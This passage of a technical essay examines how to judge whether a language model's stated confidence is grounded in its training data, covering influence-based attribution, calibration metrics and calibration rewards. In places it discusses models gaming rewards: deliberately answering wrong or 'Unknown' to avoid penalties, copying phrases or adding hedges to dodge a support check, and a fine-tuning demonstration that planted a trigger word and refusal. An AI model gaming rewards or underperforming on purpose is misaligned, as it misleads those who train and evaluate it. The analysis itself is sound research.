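Similarity was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same type of format, and about 0.0 between datasets with the same questions but different types of format, much like pairs that shared neither. Format mattered more than task throughout OLMo's pretraining and post-training, in models from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and in the Llama and Qwen families.

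The effect also appeared in LESS, a method people use to select fine-tuning data by gradient similarity to a target task. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected examples as in the pool they came from.

This could produce a ratio below 1 even for a model whose confidence is well founded. Such a model might give 0.9 for the Beinecke's opening year because it learned the date from reliable pages, and 0.3 when it has only a guess. In both cases, its exchange with the user ends with a request for a probability and a decimal. A text about probabilities between 0 and 1 has much the same form, while a news story about a library does not. If gradients depend mostly on form, the text about probabilities will score higher than the news story.

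Content texts could also rank highly because of their form. For the question "What genre is Foxy Brown?", one of the top post-training texts was a question about the genre of "Boogie Wonderland", with the answer "Disco". It scored 0.405 and counted as content, although it has nothing to do with Foxy Brown. Post-training data is full of short questions and answers, which may partly explain why OLMo2-7B's ratio was so much higher there than on pretraining data.

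Kim and colleagues don't test TracVC directly. They studied fine-tuning examples, not web pages, and excluded the embeddings, the only layer TracVC uses, so that shared vocabulary couldn't drive the similarity. That exclusion does little to defend TracVC, because its scores depend on shared vocabulary. Gradient similarity can still detect content in some settings, as it did with the altered facts in DATE-LM. Form is most likely to mislead when the competing texts differ in form, as TracVC's two sets do.

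### A control that could settle the question

Kim and colleagues recommend testing attribution methods against baselines that control for format. For TracVC, that would mean comparing texts of the same form. One could write short exchanges that all end in a probability, some about the Beinecke and some about other libraries, and then write news items that contain no probability, split the same way. If the score depends on content, texts about the Beinecke should score higher than the other texts of the same form.

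This would show whether the score can detect content, but not whether a low ratio means badly founded confidence. The decisive control would use two models whose grounds for confidence are already known. Researchers could teach both models the same invented facts, varying how many documents state each one. They could then train one model to give high confidence only for facts it had reliably learned, and the other to give 0.9 for everything, using examples with the same wording and format that differ only in the numbers. If TracVC gave both models similar ratios, its result for OLMo2-13B would be very weak evidence about whether that model's confidence is justified.

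As a further check, researchers could repeat OLMo 2's fine-tuning without the examples that contain a probability or a request for one. If the retrained model stated 0.9 confidence less often on questions it couldn't reliably answer, but still stated it on those it could, the removed examples would have been causing unfounded confidence.

### Evidence from inside the model

Experiments on models' internal activations suggest that stated confidence isn't always imitation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own answer, then asked how confident it was. They changed the activations at particular tokens to see which ones affected the confidence it stated.

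The most informative token was the line break just after the answer. When the researchers replaced its activations with those from a question on which the model had low confidence, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Using activations from a high-confidence question raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't cause these shifts, so the activations seem to carry information about confidence as well as about the answer's content. The activations also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities didn't explain.

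So at least in this model, the number depends on an evaluation of the particular answer. This finding is compatible with TracVC's if a model learns how to write a probability from generic texts but bases the number on what it has learned about the subject. TracVC doesn't separate the two. Whether a model is entitled to its confidence depends mainly on which number it gives, which is another reason to compare "0.9" with "0.5".

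However, an internal evaluation doesn't prove that the training data supports an answer. It might reflect how familiar the Beinecke is, and a model could have been trained on many texts about the building without any that give its opening date. Gemma's stated confidence also predicted correctness only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5).

Smaller models may have useful internal information that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does. If a model gives 0.9 for nearly everything, the number can't depend much on the evidence for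 any one answer. An auditor can check for this by asking the model a few hundred questions before attempting attribution.

### How post-training teaches confident wording

Two studies from 2024 showed how fine-tuning can encourage unfounded answers. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts it had not learned in pretraining. The model learned these facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Kang and colleagues found that a model tends to imitate the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data when it answers other unfamiliar questions. It tends to guess confidently if those responses were confident answers and to admit ignorance if they were admissions of ignorance.

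Suppose a model has never learned when the Beinecke Library opened, and a fine-tuning example gives "1963" as the correct response. Training on that example makes the model more likely to give that date, but also more likely to give a definite year when it has no basis for one. Thousands of such examples could establish the habit, even if every answer is true.

By 2026, researchers were comparing the stages of post-training more directly, though mostly through token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that token probabilities are usually well calibrated after pretraining and become less so in post-training. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model's probabilities became more concentrated on its preferred first token at each stage, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to RLVR. Xia and colleagues had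 tested the same series of checkpoints and found that the later stages raised TracVC's ratio. Because the model's probabilities became more extreme as the ratio moved towards content, the higher ratio is weak evidence that the model's confidence became better justified, although token probability and stated confidence can change in different ways.

The type of training matters as well as the amount. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-4B trained on identical data in three ways. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.88 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.81 after reinforcement learning and 0.79 after DPO. The supervised version was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.034. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so later fine-tuning on suitable examples can apparently repair some of the damage. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*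 (2026) reports that the best method depends on how the confidence is used. Confidence was most informative partway through a chain of reasoning after supervised fine-tuning, and most informative for comparing finished chains after reinforcement learning.

A model's earlier habits seem to affect its stated confidence even when the developer later rewards it for calibration or for abstaining. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five reinforcement learning methods for training confidence on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. All five produced better calibration when the model was first fine-tuned in a stage designed to improve it. The training questions were all mathematical, so the result may not apply to questions about dates and names.

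TracVC would probably miss much of the training data that teaches a model to sound sure. A fine-tuning response that gives a date without hedging may not include the word "confidence" or a probability, so a search for the wording of the second prompt wouldn't find it. Each such response might also have only a tiny influence. To measure their combined effect, a developer could change how certain the responses sound in a large random sample of the fine-tuning data, retrain the model, and see how much its stated confidence changes.

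## Using training data support to accept or flag an answer

An auditor who has searched the training data, estimated influence and read the influential text still has to decide whether to accept the model's confidence of 0.9. To do that, the auditor needs a procedure for turning the results into a verdict and some idea of how often the verdict will be wrong.

### From an answer to a verdict

The procedure has six steps, and each one can add an error.

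1. Choose the claim. The auditor rewrites the answer as a sentence that a document could state, such as "the Beinecke Library opened in 1963". If the question was ambiguous, this may be the wrong sentence to check. Goloburda and colleagues removed a key detail from each of 539 questions, so that the only sensible reply was to ask what the user meant. The models almost always picked one meaning and answered anyway.
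2. Search for text that states the claim. The search can miss a source or return a near copy that lacks the fact. Across all the question styles in DataDignity, the trained ranker that Li and colleagues built put a valid source in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for standard search methods.
3. Score influence. Subtracting each text's influence on a wrong answer would sharpen the ranking, but the auditor doesn't yet know which answers are wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues found that this matters little for facts, because ranking by influence on the right answer alone gave similar results. The bigger problem is that most of their top-ranked sentences didn't even name both of a fact's entities.
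4. Judge entailment. The model that judged passages for Chang and colleagues was wrong in about one in eight of the verdicts they checked. Slightly more than half of these mistakes were borderline cases, in which the passage implied the fact without quite stating it.
5. Combine the signals. The auditor merges the result with other evidence, such as token probability. A fact that many pages state will tend to have both a high token probability and an easily found source, so treating the two as independent would count the same evidence twice.
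6. Set a threshold. If a review costs a tenth as much as letting a wrong answer through, it is worth reviewing any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. Errors in the earlier steps put some answers on the wrong side of that line.

Each step can miss real support, and these errors accumulate. Suppose the search finds a supporting page 80% of the time, the influence method ranks that page highly 60% of the time, and the judge recognizes it 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, a well-supported answer passes only about 43% of the time.

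### A worked example with TrackStar's results

The study by Chang and colleagues contains enough figures for a rough calculation. Their largest model answered 3,823 of 5,415 questions correctly, or 71%. Call it a hit if at least one of TrackStar's ten top-ranked passages entails the answer, and suppose that a hit is 51.5% likely for a right answer and 28.5% likely for a wrong one. Bayes' theorem then gives

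$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{hit})=\frac{0.706\times0.515}{0.706\times0.515+0.294\times0.285}\approx0.81$$

The same calculation gives a 0.62 probability that an answer is right after a miss. Out of 1,000 answers, 448 would have hits, and 364 of those would be right. The other 552 would be misses, and 342 of those would be right. An auditor who flagged every miss would catch 210 of the 294 wrong answers, but most of the flagged answers would be correct.

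The check changes what the auditor does only if the threshold lies between 62% and 81%. With the 90% threshold from the last step, the auditor would review every answer, whether the check is a hit or a miss.

These numbers are only illustrative, because Chang and colleagues measured the 51.5% on true answers whether or not the model had given them. If the true answers that the model failed to give had hits only 28.5% of the time, the rate for answers it got right would be 61%. The chance of being right would then be 84% after a hit and 57% after a miss. The questions, the model's outputs and the top passages are public, so someone could calculate the actual hit rate for the model's correct answers without training anything.

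Some of the answers marked wrong were also defensible. If half of the answers marked wrong with hits were actually right, answers with hits would be right 91% of the time. Answers without hits would still be right 62% of the time, because the relabelling wouldn't affect them.

The 71% starting point matters even more. The sample was designed to limit the number of facts that every model got wrong, and on the full set of 1.2 million facts the same model was right only 32.4% of the time. With the same hit rates, an answer would have a 46% chance of being right after a hit and 25% after a miss, so even a supported answer would be more likely wrong than right. The hit rates would probably change too, since the full set has more obscure facts.

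For the Beinecke answer, suppose the model's confidence of 0.9 is already calibrated and that a hit or miss provides independent information. A hit would raise the probability that the answer is right to 0.94, and a miss would lower it to 0.86. A miss would have to be nine times as likely for wrong answers as for right ones to lower the probability to 0.5, but in this example it is about 1.5 times as likely.

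The calculation above counts every flagged right answer as a mistake, even if the model was only guessing. The answer about Alemayehu Shumye was right but apparently a guess, so a check on entitlement should flag it. The calculation therefore gives error rates for detecting wrong answers, not for detecting undeserved confidence. Measuring how well a check detects undeserved confidence would require a model whose grounds are known in advance, as in the control proposed for TracVC.

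### Signals that need no training data

A developer can also look for doubtful answers without using the training data. The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Another is how closely the model's answers agree in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. A third, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

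In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 signals on models that gave only a final answer. The table shows AUROC for two sizes of the open model Qwen3. Guessing would score 0.5. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Signal | TriviaQA, 1.7B model | TriviaQA, 4B model | GSM8K, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the whole answer | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
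| Agreement between samples | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

A yes-or-no signal with TrackStar's hit rates would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.515 − 0.285)/2, or about 0.62. Token probability did much better on TriviaQA with the 4B model, and the model already computes it when generating the answer. The comparison is loose because TrackStar's hit rates come from a different model and different questions, and a graded score, such as the number of supporting passages, might do better than a yes-or-no signal.

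Agreement had the best overall ranking in the study, but no single signal is best in every setting. With Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA, agreement scored 0.81 and token probability scored 0.62. Most signals were weak in the mathematics test, where the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

Probes read the model's internal activations instead. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained small classifiers to predict, from the activations on the question alone, what share of ten sampled answers would be wrong. With Qwen3.5-9B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 before the model had written anything, compared with 0.65 for a measure based on the token probabilities of the finished answer. The probe did worse on questions that need several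 steps. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.59 on these, while a probe that could also read the answer scored 0.73. Probes also need answers already marked as right or wrong, and the researchers trained a separate probe for each model and dataset.

Attribution might add to these signals when a question has several good answers. If a user asks for the name of any library at Yale, a model might divide its probability among five of them, so each gets 0.2 and looks doubtful. Goloburda and colleagues found that token probability scored 0.58 on questions with one answer but 0.42 on questions with several, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The method that did best on single-answer questions fell from 0.64 to 0.39. A search of the training data could find separate support for each of the five libraries.

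The other possibility is that the model is guessing confidently. A birthplace that it learned from a biography and one that it inferred from a surname can both have a high token probability and stay the same across samples. These signals, which take little compute, measure how strongly the model favors an answer. Only attribution is meant to identify what led the model to that answer.

No published study appears to have tested influence scores directly as a check on confidence, so whether they improve decisions in practice is unknown. Xia and colleagues used them to explain verbalized confidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that word counts from the training data added little to log-probability on TriviaQA.

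A direct test would be fairly simple with an OLMo model. Researchers could collect a few thousand answers, predict which are right from token probability, agreement and a probe, and see whether adding influence results improves the prediction on new answers. They should also try a plain BM25 search followed by an entailment judge. In the TrackStar study, BM25 found support for 84.5% of true facts, but the analysis of wrong answers used TrackStar, so there is no matching rate for how often BM25 finds "support" for an error.

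### How influence relates to uncertainty

Influence and uncertainty are mathematically close. Training determines some combinations of parameters tightly, because changing them would sharply raise the loss, and leaves others loose. Under a Gaussian approximation, the plausible parameter settings form a bell curve around the trained ones, with covariance *H*⁻¹/*n*. If *g* is the gradient of a prediction, the variance of that prediction is about

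$$\frac{1}{n}\,g^\top H^{-1} g$$

The influence function has the same form, with the gradient of the output on one side of the inverse Hessian and the gradient of a training example's loss on the other. If the output is that loss, the two gradients are identical, and the formula gives the example's self-influence, which is how much its loss would rise if the model were trained without it.

In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the gradient of the loss on the 10 is −5, so its self-influence is 25/5 = 5. The variance of the fitted mean is 1/5, so the variance of the loss on the 10 is about 25 × 1/5, which is also 5. Both quantities are zero for the number 5 because it equals the mean.

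The variance estimates how much the log-probability of the answer "1963" would rise if the developer added that question and answer to the training data. A large value means the existing data barely constrains the answer.

There is a less obvious consequence for anyone who wants to use influence as evidence of support. Some methods, including TrackStar, estimate the curvature from the training gradients themselves. If *H* is the average of *g*ᵢ*g*ᵢᵀ over the training examples, then

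$$\frac{1}{n}\,g^\top H^{-1}g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}\,g^\top H^{-1}g_i\right)^2$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared influences of all the training examples, so a prediction can have low variance only if every example has a small influence on it. Similarly, when we average forty equally noisy measurements instead of using one, each has a fortieth of the influence, and the average has a fortieth of the variance. Requiring one highly influential page would therefore be a problem even if the influence estimates were accurate.

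Low variance isn't proof of good evidence either, since copies of a misprint reduce it just as well as accurate pages.

### Daunce and gradient norms

Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Daunce*, use this link to estimate influence from uncertainty. They train slightly different copies of a model, each on a random part of the data with random changes to the training objective, and record every example's loss in each copy. A training page gets a high score for a question if their losses tend to rise and fall together across the copies. The variance of a single example's loss estimates its self-influence. Bayesian influence functions use the same idea but sample nearby parameters instead of training copies.

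The proof assumes that the random changes have a variance of 1, while the published algorithm uses a variance of 1/3. The difference doesn't affect a ranking, but anyone who wanted to read the result as an actual variance would have to correct for it.

Daunce's linear datamodeling score on a small image classifier was 0.13, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at about 0.16 as the number of trained copies grows. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 mathematics examples, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. Removing Daunce's top-ranked examples reduced accuracy more than removing LoGra's. On an instruction-following task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Daunce did better than LoGra at most removal sizes but slightly worse at the smallest.

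The method can also work through a company's fine-tuning service. In a demonstration on OpenAI's GPT models, Pan and colleagues hid a trigger word and a refusal in 500 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, and the top results for refused questions included examples with the trigger. Outsiders could do this only with fine-tuning data they supplied, so it wouldn't reveal where a GPT model learned about the Beinecke. These experiments also did not test whether the variance identifies wrong or overconfident answers.

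*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) tested a version of the variance on question answering. Outsiders can't calculate the true Hessian without the training data, and the paper shows that estimating it from other text can distort the results. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore replace the parameter covariance with the identity matrix, which reduces the variance to the squared length of the gradient. Calculating this takes one backward pass and was 46 to 107 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

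The AUROC is an average over four language models. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Output variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tokens in the answer, where *p* is the model's probability for each token.

| Signal | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
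| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

On factual recall, the gradient was barely better than guessing and added almost no predictive value beyond output variance. A plausible reason is that a model can learn a wrong fact so firmly that small changes to its parameters won't reveal the error. The gradient helped slightly on TruthfulQA, where the improvement from 0.60 to 0.63 was statistically significant. A classifier trained on three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth.

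This result is discouraging, but it doesn't test attribution, because the identity matrix contains no information about the training data. That information distinguishes a well-documented answer from a guess. In synthetic tests, using the full Hessian made almost no difference for classification but clearly improved the estimates for regression. One of the four language models was an OLMo model, so someone could repeat the experiment with curvature computed from real training data.

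### Sorting, comparing and certifying

On the current evidence, attribution could help sort answers for human review. If staff had time to check 552 of the 1,000 answers in the TrackStar example, reviewing the misses would catch 210 errors, compared with about 162 for a random selection. Token probability might catch more with far less computation, so it makes sense to use such signals first and reserve attribution for confident answers that they don't flag. Attribution also gives the reviewer documents to read. Li and colleagues recommend their system as an aid that returns possible sources to inspect, and leave calibrated confidence to future work.

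A developer could also reasonably compare groups of answers, for example by taking 500 answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 from each of two versions of a model and comparing how often influential training text supports them. The standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points, so a gap of ten points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Many of the attribution method's errors would affect both versions about equally. They would not affect answers about famous and obscure landmarks equally, because TrackStar's results depended on how common a fact was.

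The evidence is too weak to certify a single answer. In the example, nearly one in five answers with a hit would still be wrong. For a hit to raise the chance that an answer is right from 71% to 99%, it would have to be about 41 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, and TrackStar's hits were only 1.8 times as likely. Grünefeld and colleagues likewise conclude that their estimates vary too much to rely on for individual predictions. An auditor who needs to be sure of the Beinecke's opening year would do better to read the Connecticut Public item, which gives the date whether or not it influenced the model.

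## Penalizing unsupported confidence during training

An attribution signal too weak to certify a single answer might still be useful in training, because reinforcement learning averages rewards over many answers. A developer could penalize a model whenever it answers confidently and attribution finds no support for the answer. This idea competes with simpler rewards that need only an answer key, which already work fairly well.

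### The break-even rule

Give a model 1 point for a right answer, take away *k* points for a wrong one, and score "I don't know" as 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p-k(1-p)$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. With *k* = 3, a model that has a 0.9 chance of being right about the Beinecke's opening year should answer. A model with a 0.6 chance should abstain, because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so a model with any chance of being right should guess.

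Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, and that this helps explain why models still guess after post-training. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it lower than a reply containing factual errors. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they end up favoring those that lead to guessing.

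*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −56 points per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

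The paper proposes stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Four leading models from 2025 abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Proper scoring rules

A reward can also apply to the confidence a model states. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability of being right gives the best expected score. The Brier score is the usual choice. Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *v* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is −(*c* − *v*)², and its expected value is

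$$-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)\,c^2$$

The slope of this expression with respect to *c* is 2(*p* − *c*), so it peaks at *c* = *p*.

Used alone, this reward has a serious flaw. Its expected value at the peak is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be right and also zero for one that is certain to be wrong. A model could get full marks by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for correctness:

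$$R=v-(c-v)^2$$

The highest expected reward is now *p*², which rises with *p*. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating that answer's true probability. An answer of "1963" with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. With 0.6 confidence, it earns 0.84 if right and −0.36 if wrong.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that averaging a rescaled break-even rule over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives the same formula. They first tried using the break-even rule directly. For each training question, they picked a random threshold, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model barely responded to the threshold and abstained too often even when the threshold was zero. Training the model's stated confidence worked better.

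### What calibration rewards achieve

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question and varied whether these included both, one or neither of the two needed for the answer. They then tested the model on more HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets.

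| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

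A calibration error of 0.03 does not show that the model could tell which of its answers were right. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always gave 0.621 as its confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model's confidence closely matched its overall accuracy, but its Brier score was 0.21, so it was only modestly better than that constant at separating right answers from wrong ones.

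Some of this skill carries over between subjects. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA. Its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. *RL-ARC* (2026) continues the work on such rewards, keeping the Brier term and also using the confidence a model expresses about its reasoning.

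None of these rewards depends on the model's grounds for an answer. A model that infers birthplaces from surnames and is right nine times in ten gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.9. A penalty for missing support is meant for cases like this.

### Rewards that make giving up pay

A badly balanced reward can teach a model to stop attempting hard questions, a problem Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the Brier term counts double, the best expected reward for an answer with probability *p* of being correct is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. The model then does better on those questions by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of zero.

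Tan and colleagues proved a general condition for avoiding this. The reward must be proper, and when confidence is almost zero, a right answer must score at least as high as a wrong one. Doubling the Brier term breaks the condition, because the right answer then scores −1 and the wrong one 0.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several rewards. The table shows its accuracy by difficulty on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

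| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. On difficult mathematics problems, its accuracy fell to almost zero at every level. Some of its responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. A support penalty could cause the same problem, since it also lowers the expected reward for answering.

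### Adding a penalty for missing support

In the TrackStar study, the ten top-ranked passages contained support for 51.5% of true answers and 28.5% of the model's wrong ones. If a developer deducted 1 point whenever those passages contained no support, a true answer would lose 0.485 points on average and a wrong one 0.715. Most of the penalty would therefore apply equally to both, with wrong answers losing only 0.23 points more.

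Adding this penalty to the break-even rule changes the condition for answering to

$$p>\frac{k+0.715}{1+k+0.23}$$

With *k* = 3, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.88. The developer could get the same threshold without attribution by raising the penalty for wrong answers from 3 to 7.2. A model that can't predict which of its answers will have support would learn only to abstain more often.

The shared part of the penalty matters less when training compares several answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues used GRPO, which scores each response relative to the others in its group. A penalty that applies equally to every answer cancels out, leaving the 0.23. But any "I don't know" in the group avoids the shared penalty, so training still pushes the model towards abstaining.

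If the developer has an answer key, every wrong answer already loses points, so a noisy average difference of 0.23 adds little. The penalty could add more where no key exists, or where the developer wants to discourage lucky guesses. The second use depends on how the hit rates of lucky guesses differ from those of well-founded right answers, which nobody appears to have measured.

It might seem fairer to scale the penalty with stated confidence, so that an unsupported 0.9 costs more than an unsupported 0.3. Unfortunately, the scoring rule is then no longer proper. If a miss has probability *m* and costs *c* points, the expected reward is

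$$2pc-c^2-mc$$

which is highest at *c* = *p* − *m*/2. A model with a 0.9 chance of being right about the Beinecke, and about an even chance of a miss, would earn the most by stating 0.65. Users would see understated confidence even for well-documented answers.

A safer design would leave the reward unchanged and show the model the result of the support check before it states its confidence. A proper scoring rule would then reward the model for using that result only to the extent that the result predicts correctness. But this design would not penalize a model that guesses reliably, so it would improve calibration more than entitlement.

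### Quote-Tuning

The nearest actual attempt to reward a connection with training text is in *Verifiable by Design* (2024). Zhang, Marone and colleagues trained models to quote from Wikipedia, which they assumed was in the models' pretraining data. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has three steps.

1. The model writes several responses to each question.
2. A program calculates what share of each response's 25-character sequences occur word for word in Wikipedia. It then pairs a response that quotes more with one of similar length that quotes less.
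3. Direct preference optimization trains the model towards the response that quotes more.

Training used 20,000 real search queries. On new queries, the share of matching sequences in Llama 2 7B's responses rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. On questions from a Reddit forum that was not used in training, it rose from 26.8% to 41.4%. Before training, the model said that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. Afterwards it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, in wording largely taken from Wikipedia.

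The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the reward did not measure truth. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to Wikipedia's reliability, which seems plausible. If they are right, the result might not hold for a whole web corpus, where a model could just as easily quote misconceptions.

The side effects were small. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and the share of informative answers on TruthfulQA fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, apparently because the model more often declined to answer. Quote-Tuning used no influence estimates, so it didn't test whether the model answered because of the pages it quoted.

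### Checking claims against retrieved evidence

A reward can also depend on what a response claims, regardless of how it is worded. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which Tian and others built preference pairs using an automatic measure of factuality. The measure splits a text into short claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method that attaches a confidence to every sentence and rewards that confidence according to whether the sentence is judged correct.

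This kind of check doesn't need gradients and could miss less support. BM25 found a supporting passage for 84.5% of the true facts in the TrackStar study, so a 1-point penalty for finding no support would lower a true answer's score by only 0.155 points on average. It's unknown how often a search would find apparent support for false answers. To separate true from false better than TrackStar did, it would have to do so for fewer than 61.5% of them, which doesn't seem hard.

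But retrieved evidence shows only that a claim has support. If a model guesses "1963" and a search then finds the Connecticut Public item, the guess earns the full reward. A developer who wants to penalize lucky guesses would still need some test of what influenced the answer.

### Meeting the target without better grounds

A model could reduce a support penalty by copying common phrases. The clause "Beinecke Library opened in 1963" contains seven overlapping 25-character sequences, none of which covers both the full name and the year. If Wikipedia contained that clause and a model answered "Beinecke Library opened in 1964", six of the seven sequences would still match. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that many short quotes count as much as a few long ones. Their models learned to copy more, as intended, but the study did not measure how often the copied text supported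 the claim around it.

A model can also avoid the penalty by leaving things out, and the Quote-Tuning experiments show a mild form of this. Without the requirement that paired responses have similar lengths, the trained model's responses averaged 106 tokens instead of 118.

The penalty would fall most heavily on answers that a model works out for itself. Ruis and colleagues found almost no answers to calculations among the influential documents. A penalty of 1 would cancel the whole reward for nearly all such answers, so a model would do better to recite facts or abstain. Nobody has reported models making this shift. Quote-Tuning lowered the score on GSM8K's mathematics problems by 1.1 points, a drop similar to those on the other benchmarks. But the "Unknown" responses that Tan and colleagues observed show that models give up on hard questions when the reward favors doing so.

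If the penalty applied only to confident wording, a model could avoid it by adding "I believe" to every sentence. Hedges already carry little information about accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. These results are not evidence that models game a penalty. Scoring a stated number with a proper scoring rule is harder to game, because the model loses points for low confidence whenever its answer is right.

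A model could also learn to exploit errors in the attribution method. Gradient similarity often reflects a text's form more than its content, so an encyclopedic style might raise an answer's influence scores even if the model has learned no new facts. This is speculation, and testing it would require a training run with influence scores in the reward.

### Influence scores in a training loop

No published training run appears to have used influence scores to reward or penalize a model's answers according to how well the training data supports them, but researchers have used the scores for related purposes. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses them to filter a model's responses during reinforcement learning. The method takes the dot product of each response's gradient with the average gradient on a validation set, and keeps the response for the next update only if the result is positive.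 *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) measures how individual human judgments affect a reward model, which helps developers audit those judgments.

The filter is practical because it compares a validation set with a limited number of recent responses, all under the current parameters. A support penalty would have to compare every response with the pretraining corpus. Even if a thousand machines could read the whole index in an hour, reading it once for each of 500 training updates would take about three weeks.

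The index would also go out of date. Each update changes the model's parameters and therefore every document's gradient, so the program would soon be comparing a new model's answer with gradients computed from an old model. Each rebuild of the index for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion tokens would take about five days on a thousand processors. How quickly the scores become unreliable is an open question. A developer could measure this by rebuilding a small index at several points in a training run and comparing the rankings.

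Because of saturation, training can change the influence scores even if the evidence stays the same. If the probability of a well-supported answer rose from 0.9 to 0.99, its scores would fall to about a tenth of what they were, and the answer could start to be penalized. Ranking the documents or using log-odds gradients would avoid this.

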